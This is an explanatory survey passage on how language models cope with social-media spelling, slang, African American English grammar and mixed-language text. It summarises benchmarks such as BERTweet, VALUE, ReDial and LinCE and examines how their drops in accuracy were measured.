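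Much English social-media spelling is conventional enough to correct from a list. Replacing each word with its most frequent correction in the training data reduced errors by 64.9% in English, but only 14.5% in Turkish. Reading bytes instead of word pieces also helped. Without the Wikipedia stage, ByT5, which reads bytes, reduced errors by 59.2% on average, compared with 33.6% for a related model that reads word pieces.

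Normalisation did much less for the programs that used its output. The organisers trained a parser, which works out the grammatical relations between words, on more formal text and ran it on posts before and after normalisation. The winning system's corrections raised the average share of words the parser analysed correctly only from 62.5% to 64.2%. The effect ranged from a gain of 5 points on one set of English tweets to a loss of about 1 point on another. One likely reason is that posts keep their informal grammar even after their spelling is standardised.

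General-purpose models have not made normalisation easy. In *MultiLexNorm++*, Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added five Asian languages to the test. In the system they built, one program finds the words to change, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rewrites those that a word list can't settle. This system reduced errors by an average of 53.5%, compared with 53.6% for a retrained version of Samuel and Straka's system. On Korean, both systems made more wrong changes than right ones.

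### Training on tweets

The alternative is to leave the posts as written and train the model on more of them. In *BERTweet*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) pretrained a model with BERT's architecture on 850 million English tweets. They compared it with a RoBERTa model of the same design trained on twice as much text, mainly books, news and web pages. They ran each test with the original spelling and again after normalising words with a dictionary. In both versions they replaced user names and links with markers, and emoji with words.

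| Task on tweets | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, normalised | BERTweet, original | BERTweet, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.7 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Finding names | 52.2 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 55.6 |
| Judging sentiment | 71.6 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| Detecting irony | 71.0 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.3 |

BERTweet beat the smaller RoBERTa on all four tasks. Normalising the tweets to standard spelling lowered each of BERTweet's scores slightly and moved RoBERTa's by only 0.2 points in either direction, so even the model without special training on tweets gained almost nothing from it. A larger RoBERTa scored slightly higher than BERTweet at finding names (56.9) but lower on sentiment and irony.

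*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) combines seven tweet classification tasks, including detecting irony and hate speech and predicting which emoji the writer used. RoBERTa averaged 61.3 across the tasks. Further training on 60 million tweets raised its average to 65.2, while a model trained only on those tweets averaged 61.0. Training on general text therefore helped when tweets were limited. BERTweet was trained without general text, but on 14 times as many tweets.

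The same experiment shows that a model can improve on tweets without a better tokenizer. The best model gained 3.9 points with RoBERTa's original tokenizer, so the gain did not come from splitting the text into fewer pieces. That tokenizer produced only 0.5% to 6.8% more pieces than one built from tweets, depending on the task.

### What "doin" tells a reader

Normalisation may fail to help because it deletes information. "Just doin my job" and "Just doing my job" have the same literal meaning but give different impressions of the writer. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) summarises research on speech which found that Americans associate "workin" with the South and tend to think speakers who say "working" sound more intelligent.

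Nguyen and Rosseel tested whether language models form similar impressions of spelling. They wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, and 217 people born in the UK rated how formal each tweet was, how careful its writer was and how old the writer might be. Twelve models answered the same questions. The table gives the average change in rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, when a non-standard spelling replaced the standard one:

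| Spelling | Formality, people | Formality, GPT-5 | Carefulness, people | Carefulness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped g ("doin") | −47 | −42 | −41 | −53 |
| Digit for a sound ("l8") | −56 | −49 | −34 | −62 |
| Swapped letters ("certianly") | −30 | −33 | −50 | −72 |

People distinguished stylistic spellings from accidental ones, rating "l8" as very informal but only moderately careless, and swapped letters as very careless but only moderately informal. GPT-5 showed the same tendency, but it rated every non-standard spelling as more careless than people did, with the largest gap for "l8". People also guessed that writers who used non-standard spelling were younger, 22 on average instead of 33.

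GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, where 1 means identical rankings. That overstates the agreement, since a trivial program that scored standard spellings high and all others low reached 0.72. When the researchers compared only how much each spelling change shifted the ratings, GPT-5's correlation was 0.52 and the trivial program's was about zero. GPT-5's correlation fell to 0.17 when it received each tweet alone, as a model normally would.

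When asked for the standard form of each variant without a surrounding sentence, most of the 12 models got every one right, so their judgements did not result from an inability to read the words. The test was easy because the variants were common, but it covered the kinds of spelling that normalisation was meant to fix.

Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, discusses a proposal to call noise "harmful" if removing it improves a model's performance and "useful" if removing it hurts performance. By that standard, the spellings in the tweets were mildly useful to BERTweet. Borenstein objects that the standard measures only the effect on the model. Editing out a group's way of writing can erase part of what its members express, even if scores rise.

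### Slang and new words

A model that reads "doin" correctly may still fail on a word it has never learned. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) explains that slang writers either coin a word or give an old one a new meaning. Reused words are difficult because their spelling doesn't signal the new sense. In "this song is fire", for example, "fire" is an ordinary token. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) identifies this reuse as a particular difficulty in detecting slang on Reddit, since the model has to infer the meaning from the surrounding conversation.

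In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), models defined queer slang better when they were told that the term was slang or saw it in a sentence than when they saw the term alone. Their definitions remained below the human level in every condition.

Korean researchers have produced the most detailed tests of new words. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,785 words that had appeared in Korean news since 2020 and tested nine models on completing sentences with them, identifying their parts, sorting them by subject and defining them. On most tasks the average score was between 30 and 50 out of 100. The words came from edited newspapers, so misspelling does not explain the low scores. Most of the models were also released after most of the words appeared, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the words may be too rare in training text.

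Many of the words are blends, such as "danmato", from "dalda" ("to be sweet") and "tomato". Korean speakers can often work out the meaning of a blend they have never seen, so a model with a low score may be poor at inferring meaning from a word's form, as well as not knowing enough words.

*KoAGE* (2026) separates Korean words from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Commercial models defined 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. Providing a single example sentence added about 20 points, but the models still failed to define two thirds of the later words. Models with more recent cutoffs defined more new words overall, but those compared by year defined only 13–30% of the words from their own cutoff year, regardless of their general ability.

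Multiple-choice tests make this weakness hard to see. In *KoAGE*, models chose the right answer 85.9% of the time in a selection task on words they could not define. *Far Out* (2026) found a similar contrast for Australian and Indian English slang, where average accuracy reached about 80% when models chose among given terms but was much lower when they had to supply the term themselves.

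## How well do models handle African American English?

Models score lower on African American English (AAE) than on Standard American English (SAE) in almost every test that compares the two, but the drop ranges from under one point to more than ten. Slang and unfamiliar spelling cause some of the drop, as they do in social-media writing generally. AAE also has its own grammar, which differs from SAE's even when all the words are common and spelled in the usual way.

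### Some rules of AAE grammar

The table gives five of these rules. The first four examples are from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), and the last is from *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026).

| Rule | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Copula deletion (leaving out "is" or "are") | We better than before | We are better than before |
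| Negative concord (two negatives, one negation) | He don't have no camera | He doesn't have a camera |
| Completive "done" (a finished action) | I done wrote it | I had written it |
| Existential "it" | It's some milk in the fridge | There is some milk in the fridge |
| Habitual "be" (a repeated action) | He be walking to school | He usually walks to school |

Some of these forms express distinctions that SAE makes in other ways. "He be walking to school" describes a habit, while "he walking to school" normally describes what he is doing now, so a reader who takes "be" for a mistake and corrects it to "is" changes the meaning. Negative concord is also easy to misread, because the second negative does not cancel the first, as in the Spanish "no tengo nada" ("I have nothing").

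How often AAE speakers use these forms depends on the person and the setting. Some, including negative concord, are also common in other English dialects.

### Tweets from African American neighbourhoods

Researchers first needed a large collection of written African American English (AAE). In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) used the locations of tweets to find it, because searching Twitter for known AAE words would have found mainly what they already knew. They collected 59.2 million geotagged tweets from 2.8 million people in the United States and looked up the racial and ethnic makeup of the census area each tweet came from, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. For each author, they then averaged the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents over all the places the author had tweeted from.

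Not everyone in a mostly Black neighbourhood speaks AAE, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to learn which words went with each of the four groups. They assumed that users write like their neighbours, but allowed for any single tweet to differ. They kept the users whose words the model mostly assigned to one group, which gave them 830,000 "AA-aligned" tweets and 7.3 million "white-aligned" ones. As a check, they searched both sets for known AAE grammar. Habitual "be" was 12 times as frequent in the AA-aligned tweets, and completive "done" was 9 times as frequent.

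Blodgett and colleagues then tested programs that identify a text's language. One popular program, langid.py, labelled 13.2% of the AA-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. The researchers read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own program had not recognised as English, and only three were clearly in another language.

AA-aligned tweets are shorter on average, and short texts are harder to identify. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, therefore compared 20,000 tweets of similar length. These are the percentages that four programs recognised as English:

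| Program | Up to 5 words, AA-aligned | Up to 5 words, white-aligned | Over 15 words, AA-aligned | Over 15 words, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

The gap was largest for very short tweets and nearly closed for long ones, where Twitter's program did better on the AA-aligned tweets. But 41.7% of AA-aligned tweets had five words or fewer. An analyst who collected opinions only from tweets Twitter labelled as English would undercount very short AA-aligned tweets by 27% relative to white-aligned ones.

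Spelling was probably the main cause. langid.py classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The program classifies text by short sequences of characters, and "af" and "den" are both common Danish words. Blodgett and colleagues largely fixed the problem with a simple change: they had the program accept a tweet as English if its vocabulary was typical of American users. This raised the share of strongly AA-aligned tweets recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%.

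The gaps were larger for parsers. SyntaxNet, a Google parser, got 80.4% of the grammatical relations right in white-aligned tweets and 64.0% in AA-aligned ones, so its error rate was 1.8 times as high on the AA-aligned tweets. A Stanford parser scored 71.0% and 50.0%. The test covered only 100 tweets per group and only the relations of one main word in each tweet.

None of these programs was a pretrained language model, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. The two sets of tweets differ in subject, spelling and grammar, so the gaps cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

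### VALUE, a benchmark rewritten by rules

Ziems and colleagues kept the subject matter the same by converting GLUE, the older benchmark of English tasks, from SAE into AAE. They wrote a program for each of 11 grammatical features that linguists had described. The program for negative concord, for example, looks for a negated verb with an indefinite object, such as "a camera", and changes "a" to "no".

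The researchers also needed AAE vocabulary, and knew of no complete dictionary. They trained word vectors on the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected and took a list of known word pairs, one SAE and one AAE. Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair and averaging the results gave a direction in the vector space:

c = average of (x − y) over the known pairs,

where x and y are the vectors of the two words in a pair. They then looked for other pairs of similar words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as c. After they had removed bad matches such as "mom" and "gramps" by hand, 1,988 pairs remained. The program replaces any SAE word on the list with one of its AAE counterparts, chosen at random.

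AAE speakers from Atlanta checked the grammar rules, with three judging each of 2,556 converted sentences. For every rule checked, a majority of the three accepted more than 91% of the changes, and all three accepted 58% to 85%, depending on the rule. In early discussions, the speakers differed mostly over what someone would say in a given social setting, and less over grammar. The rules also sometimes caused errors, such as removing the possessive "'s" from the brand name "Reese's Pieces".

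The speakers did not check the vocabulary list in this way, and it contains some doubtful entries. One of its replacements for "probably" is "def", which usually means "definitely".

Finally, the speakers helped build a gold test set by either confirming the program's version of each sentence or writing their own. The gold set for SST-2, the task of judging whether a film review is positive, has 592 sentences. The speakers wrote only 188 of these themselves, and the program produced the rest, about two thirds of the set.

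The researchers fine-tuned a small RoBERTa model on SAE alone or on both varieties. Its accuracy on SST-2 was as follows:

| Training text | SAE test | AAE grammar only | AAE grammar and vocabulary | Gold set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 94.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| SAE and AAE | 94.8% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 93.2% |

When the program applied all its changes, the score of the model trained on SAE fell 2.2 points to 92.4%. Its error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a ratio of 1.41. The gold score of 92.0% gives a ratio of 1.48, but the difference between the two scores amounts to two or three sentences in a set of 592. Grammar changes alone lowered the score by 1.4 points, so unknown words were not the only cause of the loss.

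The paper's "1.5% drop on SST-2" is the difference between two scores on the same AAE sentences, 93.9% for the model fine-tuned on both SAE and AAE and 92.4% for the model fine-tuned without AAE. It measures the effect of leaving AAE out of fine-tuning, not the effect of changing the test from SAE to AAE. That change still lowered the score of the model trained on both varieties by 0.9 points.

Drops on most of the other tasks were smaller. The model lost 0.8 points on MNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, the researchers also applied one feature at a time and counted how many correct answers became wrong:

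| Feature | Correct answers that became wrong | Sentence pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 6.9% | 625 |
| AAE vocabulary | 5.9% | 4,902 |
| Dropped "who" or "that" | 5.9% | 324 |
| Dropped "is", "are" and other auxiliaries | 4.2% | 1,477 |
| "Been" and "done" | 3.1% | 457 |
| Verb endings ("she study") | 2.9% | 1,526 |

Negative inversion, as in "don't no suffering last forever", had the highest error rate at 9.1%, but that was one error in 11 pairs. Negative concord most often made the model predict a contradiction where there was none, as when the second sentence contained "and not see no resemblance". The model may have treated the extra negative as a sign of contradiction regardless of what the sentence denied.

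These rates are much higher than the 0.8-point drop because they include only answers that went from right to wrong. Rewording a sentence also turns some wrong answers into right ones, and the drop is the net change.

### Predicting tweets in AAE and White English

Another way to test a model is to see how well it predicts text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, did this with the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected, a test it calls TwitterAAE. The score is in bits per byte:

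bits per byte = −log₂(P) / N,

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text and N is the text's length in bytes. The lower the score, the better the model predicts the text. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion weights, did best on the White English tweets. It scored 1.506 on those tweets and 2.114 on the AAE tweets, which means it gave each byte an average probability of about 35% in White English and 23% in AAE. Every model did worse on the AAE tweets, where all of them scored above 2.0. Almost all scored below 1.9 on White English.

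The comparison is weak evidence about grammar alone, because the two sets of tweets also differ in topic and spelling. Among the words most typical of each group, Blodgett and colleagues found that 79% of the AA-aligned words were missing from a large dictionary, compared with 58% of the white-aligned words. Spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about" are hard to predict for a model that has rarely seen them. AA-aligned tweets are also shorter, which gives a model less context to predict from.

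It is also uncertain how much AAE some collections of tweets contain. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans read the endings of tweets that the researchers used as examples of AAE, and on average disagreed that these endings contained AAE features. They judged only the short endings, so features elsewhere in the tweets would not have counted.

### Problems rewritten by AAE speakers

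Much better evidence comes from ReDial, a parallel test set that Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) present in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 programming, logic, mathematics and planning problems from seven benchmarks. A planning problem lists the steps of a project, such as making a video game, with the time each takes and the order they must follow, and the model must find the shortest possible total time.

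Other AAE speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural. People who don't speak AAE, and then GPT-4o, checked that they kept the essential information. In one mathematics problem, "How much money is John missing if he has $50" became "How much money John be missin' if he got $50". The writers also rewrote the instructions in AAE, changing "encode the final answer" to "wrap that answer up".

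The researchers tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the average shares of problems solved, without any request to reason step by step:

| Problems | SAE | AAE | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 63.2% | 56.3% | 10.9% | 1.19 |
| Logic | 62.2% | 56.4% | 9.3% | 1.15 |
| Mathematics | 76.8% | 70.6% | 8.1% | 1.27 |
| Planning | 30.2% | 21.2% | 29.8% | 1.13 |
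| All | 59.7% | 52.9% | 11.4% | 1.17 |

The paper's detailed results show that its main tables swap the headings for logic and mathematics. Planning has by far the largest relative drop but the smallest error ratio, because the models failed most planning problems in SAE too.

Stronger models also scored lower in AAE. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 81.0%, and GPT-4o from 83.2% to 71.6%. About four fifths of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On the other problems combined, it lost about 3 points. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, it solved 66.2% of the planning problems in AAE. It could evidently interpret most of them, but often failed without that prompt.

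Lin and colleagues also asked models to rephrase each problem in standard English before solving it. This raised scores on AAE, but they stayed below the original SAE scores, and the models produced more text.

### Is AAE just unfamiliar text?

A simple explanation for the drop is that models were trained on less AAE and assign it lower probability. Lin and colleagues measured this probability using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average perplexity was 9.4 on the SAE problems and 17.5 on the AAE versions. The problems were the same, so the gap does not come from a difference in topic. But the writers changed spelling and phrasing as well as grammar.

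The researchers then added noise to the SAE problems by inserting, deleting and replacing characters and words until the text was at least as improbable as the AAE versions. If improbability alone explained the models' difficulty with AAE, they should have done at least as badly on the noisy SAE problems. Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium did worse on AAE, but Phi-3-Mini, the smallest of the three models, did not.

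This is good evidence that something besides improbability affects the larger models, though it doesn't show what. Edits that produce the same perplexity can differ in how much they disrupt a text. A few random typos can make a text very improbable while leaving the important numbers and conditions readable, whereas the AAE writers reworded whole sentences.

Grammar alone does not seem to explain the difference either. The researchers used rules to add AAE grammar to the SAE problems, and scores generally fell further as the amount of AAE grammar increased. But even when they applied every rule wherever possible, most models' scores fell much less than on the human-written versions. Many of the words that best distinguished the human-written versions from SAE, such as "up" in "wrap it up", belong to conversational phrases that the rules do not produce.

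Some of the drop in performance on ReDial may come from how the problems were rewritten or scored. GPT-4o sometimes read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general request rather than an instruction to name the function python_function. A function with the wrong name fails the test even if it is otherwise correct. In a problem about a bakery, the AAE version mentions "4 fewer boxes of apple pie" on Saturday than on Sunday, and then "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. GPT-4o took the second phrase to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which contradicts the first. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure of the model, but a human reader might well have misread the phrase too.

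### Which grammatical features matter most?

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, tested the rules of six dialects one by one. They converted multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with Multi-VALUE, a successor to VALUE that draws its rules from a linguistic atlas of English varieties, but left the answers and any supporting text unchanged. The table shows accuracy for AAE on two of their three benchmarks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google) and MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects).

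| Model | BoolQ, SAE | BoolQ, AAE | MMLU, SAE | MMLU, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 71.3% | 67.7% | 34.1% | 34.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.4% | 82.6% | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.7% | 85.8% | 71.5% | 69.2% |

On the third benchmark, a set of school science questions, no model lost more than 1 point. These drops are much smaller than the "up to a 20% reduction" in the paper's abstract, which covers all the dialects and counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. By this measure, Gemma 2B lost 15.6 points on MMLU in AAE, although its overall score was 0.1 points higher than in SAE. The model was mostly guessing, which would score 25% on four-option questions, and the change of wording turned about as many wrong answers into right ones as the reverse. Its 15.6-point loss therefore mainly measures how unstable its answers are.

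Three rules stood out for causing large drops in several dialects: existential "it", "y'all" in place of "you", and dropping "is" or "are" before a noun. Pan and colleagues looked at the questions that each rule applied to and that the models had answered correctly in SAE. In the three American dialects that use these rules, including AAE, one of them alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss from applying all the dialect's rules together.

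Across all the questions each feature applied to, existential "it" lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, "y'all" by 1.3 and the dropped verb by 1.0. Existential "it" can mislead a reader who doesn't know the construction, because the "it" in "Is it a difference between" two things seems to refer to something mentioned earlier. The effect of "y'all" is harder to explain, since the word is widely known. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no when asked whether you can drive with a beer in Texas, but answered yes when the question used "y'all" instead of "you". Failures like this look more like sensitivity to wording than ignorance of the dialect.

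Negative concord lowered performance the most among the well-tested features in VALUE, but it is not among the three. The two studies used different tasks, and negation matters more when the task is to detect contradictions.

### Recorded conversation in 2026

Rules and rewritten problems both start from SAE, but De Timmerman and colleagues used interviews in which AAE speakers talked with an African American interviewer they knew well. They asked two smaller models from 2025 whether each of 100 five-turn extracts contained any of five features, including copula deletion, habitual "be" and negative concord. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

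The models rarely missed a feature, but they often reported one that wasn't there. Without reasoning, Gemini found 95% of the features on average, but only about half of its reports were right. With reasoning and instructions it had written itself, it found 98% and was right 85% of the time. A single linguist who did not speak AAE supplied the correct answers, and each feature occurred in only 11 to 30 of the extracts. Even so, these results make it unlikely that a reasoning model fails on AAE simply because it cannot recognise these constructions. The study has no SAE version of the interviews, so it cannot show whether the models understood AAE less well than SAE.

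In a separate task, the models wrote the next turn of each conversation. Between 5.0% and 7.5% of their turns contained at least one of the five features, compared with 14% of the 100 turns spoken by people. Gemini with reasoning, which was the best at detecting AAE, used it least.

Other models overuse some features and neglect others. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared generated text with tweets and found that a Llama model used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people did, but habitual "be" only a tenth as often. A model that replies in SAE may still serve AAE speakers well, however. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers gave chatbots lower ratings when the chatbots used more AAE features.

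### Why do reasoning tests show larger drops than classification tests?

With AAE input, RoBERTa lost 2.3% of its score on SST-2, while the models tested on ReDial lost 11.4% of theirs on average. But errors rose more on SST-2, by 41% compared with 17% on ReDial, because RoBERTa made few errors on SST-2 to begin with. The larger drop in score on ReDial therefore doesn't by itself show that dialect interferes with reasoning in particular.

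The two tests also differ in how their AAE was written. A program made most of the changes in VALUE, while people rewrote the ReDial problems in full, including the instructions. When Lin and colleagues applied rules to the reasoning problems instead, most of the performance drops were smaller. Part of the difference between the tests therefore comes from how the text was rewritten, not from the task.

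The task probably matters too. As with typos, a model that misreads one phrase is more likely to get a planning problem wrong than to misjudge whether a film review is positive.

But a test that used one method of rewriting for both kinds of question found the opposite pattern. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a language model convert questions into AAE, using grammatical rules and no phonetic spellings. They then asked seven models to reason step by step. Averaged over the seven, accuracy changed as follows:

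| Questions | SAE | AAE | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science (MMLU) | 70.5% | 59.4% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.4% | 10.3 points |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | 64.4% | 57.1% | 7.3 points |
| Logic puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 47.0% | 43.2% | 3.8 points |

GPT-4 lost 14.2 points on social science but only 1.8 on the logic puzzles, which suggests that dialect does not mainly disrupt reasoning.

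The conversion may have inflated some of these drops. When Zhou and colleagues converted the AAE questions back into SAE, 93.7% still had the same meaning, so some may have changed along the way. Exam questions in law or history often depend on exact wording, so rewriting can easily change what they ask. On the same benchmark, Mistral 7B lost only 1.8 points under Pan and colleagues' rules, while the Mistral 7B model in Zhou and colleagues' study lost about 4 to 6 points, depending on the subject. Together, the results suggest that the size of a drop depends less on whether a question requires reasoning than on how thoroughly it was rewritten and how many of its details the answer depends on.

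## What happens when people mix languages in one sentence?

Most models score lower when researchers put foreign words into English text, but they often score higher when researchers put English words into text in another language. Nearly all of these measurements come from sentences mixed by a program, and some of the largest drops come from sentences few bilingual people would write.

An example is "Nevesti-mii i s-a făcut rău pe loc, am dus-o ins Krankenhaus", which means "My wife fell ill on the spot, I took her to the hospital". It is Romanian except for the last two words, which are German for "to the hospital". Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce it from a Romanian sentence ending in "la spital" (*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*).

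Romanian is the matrix language of this sentence, which means it supplies the grammar. German is the embedded language, which supplies words that fit into the Romanian structure. The terms come from the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton. A matrix language does not have to supply most of the words. In "Everything din wood, quality Norwegian" ("Everything made of wood, Norwegian quality"), from the same study, only "din" is Romanian, but the adjective follows its noun as it would in Romanian.

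The most common measure of how much a text mixes languages is the Code-Mixing Index (CMI). Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, give its original form:

CMI = 100 × (1 − m / (n − u)),

where n is the number of words, u is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names and hashtags, and m is the number in the most frequent language. The hospital sentence has 11 words, counting hyphenated forms as one, and 9 of them are Romanian. Its index is 100 × (1 − 9/11), or about 18. Text in a single language scores 0.

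The sentence about Norwegian wood scores 20, almost the same as the hospital sentence, although it reads far less naturally. The index counts words and ignores where the switches fall. *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora* (Gambäck and Das, 2016) therefore added the number of switch points. One later version, without the factor of 100, is (n − m + P) / n, where P is the number of switches. It gives 0.27 for the hospital sentence, which switches once, and 0.60 for the Norwegian wood sentence, which switches twice in five words. Researchers use several versions under the same name, so values from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

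### GLUECoS and LinCE

Two benchmarks combine earlier collections of code-switched text, mostly from social media. *GLUECoS* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020) covers six tasks in English mixed with either Hindi or Spanish. *LinCE* (Aguilar, Kar and Solorio, 2020) covers four tasks and four language pairs: Spanish-English, Hindi-English, Nepali-English, and Modern Standard Arabic with Egyptian Arabic.

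The main model in both was multilingual BERT, which Google had pretrained on text in 104 languages. The table gives its accuracy or F1 score after fine-tuning, with a range where a task had several datasets:

| Task | LinCE | GLUECoS |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the language of each word | 84.1–98.5 | 95.9–96.0 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 89.3–97.0 | 63.4–93.3 |
| Finding names | 63.6–76.0 | 59.7–75.0 |
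| Judging sentiment | 60.2 | 58.2–66.0 |
| Answering questions | not included | 72.0 |
| Judging whether one text follows from another | not included | 61.1 |

Pretraining helped. Multilingual BERT averaged 82.9 on the LinCE benchmark, compared with 78.6 for the older pretrained model ELMo and 73.2 for a network without pretraining. Multilingual BERT usually identified the language of a word correctly, but it did much worse on tasks that depend on meaning. The inference task in GLUECoS has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

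Khanuja and colleagues then trained multilingual BERT further on millions of artificially mixed sentences and a small number of real ones. This raised most scores slightly, but the question answering score fell by 4 points. The inference score rose by 2 points, or about three more correct answers in a test of 130. Tarunesh, Kumar and Jyothi (2021), in *From Machine Translation to Code-Switching*, gained about 1 point on inference and sentiment with better artificial sentences. Extra training on text in one language gave about half of the inference gain, which they attribute to the text's similar subject matter.

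Neither benchmark includes single-language versions of its texts, so the scores show that these tasks were hard for multilingual BERT, but not how much of the difficulty came from mixing languages.

### Foreign nouns in English, and English nouns elsewhere

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, measured the drop directly by altering existing tests. They used Belebele (reading comprehension), MMLU (exam questions) and XNLI (inference), all of which exist in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced nouns in the English questions with the matching nouns from the Arabic, German, French or Chinese version, under instructions to keep each sentence grammatical. The researchers then tested eight open models. These are the average accuracies of four of them:

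| Model | English | Arabic nouns | German nouns | French nouns | Chinese nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| Llama 8B | 59% | 48% | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Llama 70B | 70% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 72B | 69% | 65% | 66% | 65% | 65% |

The largest models lost 3 to 4 points and Llama 3B lost 4 to 7. However, Llama 70B was hardly more robust than Llama 3B when measured by error ratio. Foreign nouns raised Llama 70B's errors by 10–13% and Llama 3B's by 9–15%.

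Arabic nouns lowered the average score most, but Chinese nouns lowered it no more than French ones. This only partly fits Mohamed and colleagues' expectation that languages more distant from English would lower scores more. A model's proficiency in the embedded language also seems to matter. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, lost 3 points with Arabic nouns and 5 or 6 with nouns from the other languages.

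The reverse experiment put English nouns into questions in the other four languages. Mistral 7B's accuracy on Arabic questions rose from 35% to 48%, closing more than half of the gap between its Arabic and English scores. Llama 70B rose from 61% to 66% in Arabic but stayed the same in German and French, which it already handled almost as well as English. Of the 32 combinations of model and language, only one got worse, by about a point.

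An English noun probably helps because it translates a key word for a model that handles the surrounding language poorly. An Arabic noun in an English question makes a key word harder for the model. The effect of mixing therefore depends on whether the new words are easier or harder for the model than the ones they replace.

Telling the models that the text mixed languages lowered Llama 70B's score to 50–64% but raised Qwen 72B's to 70–72%, above its score on plain English. The instruction must therefore have helped Qwen with something other than the foreign nouns, perhaps with the form of the answer.

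### Factual questions in 12 language pairs

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, January 2026) made a larger comparison using harder questions. They came from SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions that models must answer from memory. GPT-5.2 mixed each question with 12 other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Toba Batak, which is spoken in Indonesia. For Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, it wrote the non-English words both in their own script and in Latin letters.

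The 11 models scored 16.9 on average in plain English and 14.6 on the mixed questions. The relative drop, calculated for each model and then averaged, was about 11%. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, fell from 40.1 to 36.8, while the open model GPT-OSS 120B fell from 28.3 to 22.2. Two models' scores barely changed, but both were below 9 in plain English, which left little room for a drop.

Winata and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models wrote out before answering. It was always in English, even when most of the question was not. Another model, used as a judge, flagged more unsupported claims and unjustified conclusions when the question mixed languages. These errors don't show that the model misread the question, since it could also have been guessing at a fact it lacked.

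Native speakers rated the generated mixed-language questions for naturalness and accuracy on a five-point scale. Questions with the grammar of the non-English language averaged 3.9 for naturalness, and those with English grammar averaged 3.0. The Toba Batak questions were among the worst, averaging 2.7 or less on both measures. A model's low score on those questions may therefore be partly due to faults in the questions.

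### Satire in mixed Romanian

Smădu and colleagues compared ways of mixing languages in more detail. They took about 13,900 sentences from Romanian satirical and regular news sites and mixed them with English, German, French or Italian. The task was to decide whether a sentence was satirical.

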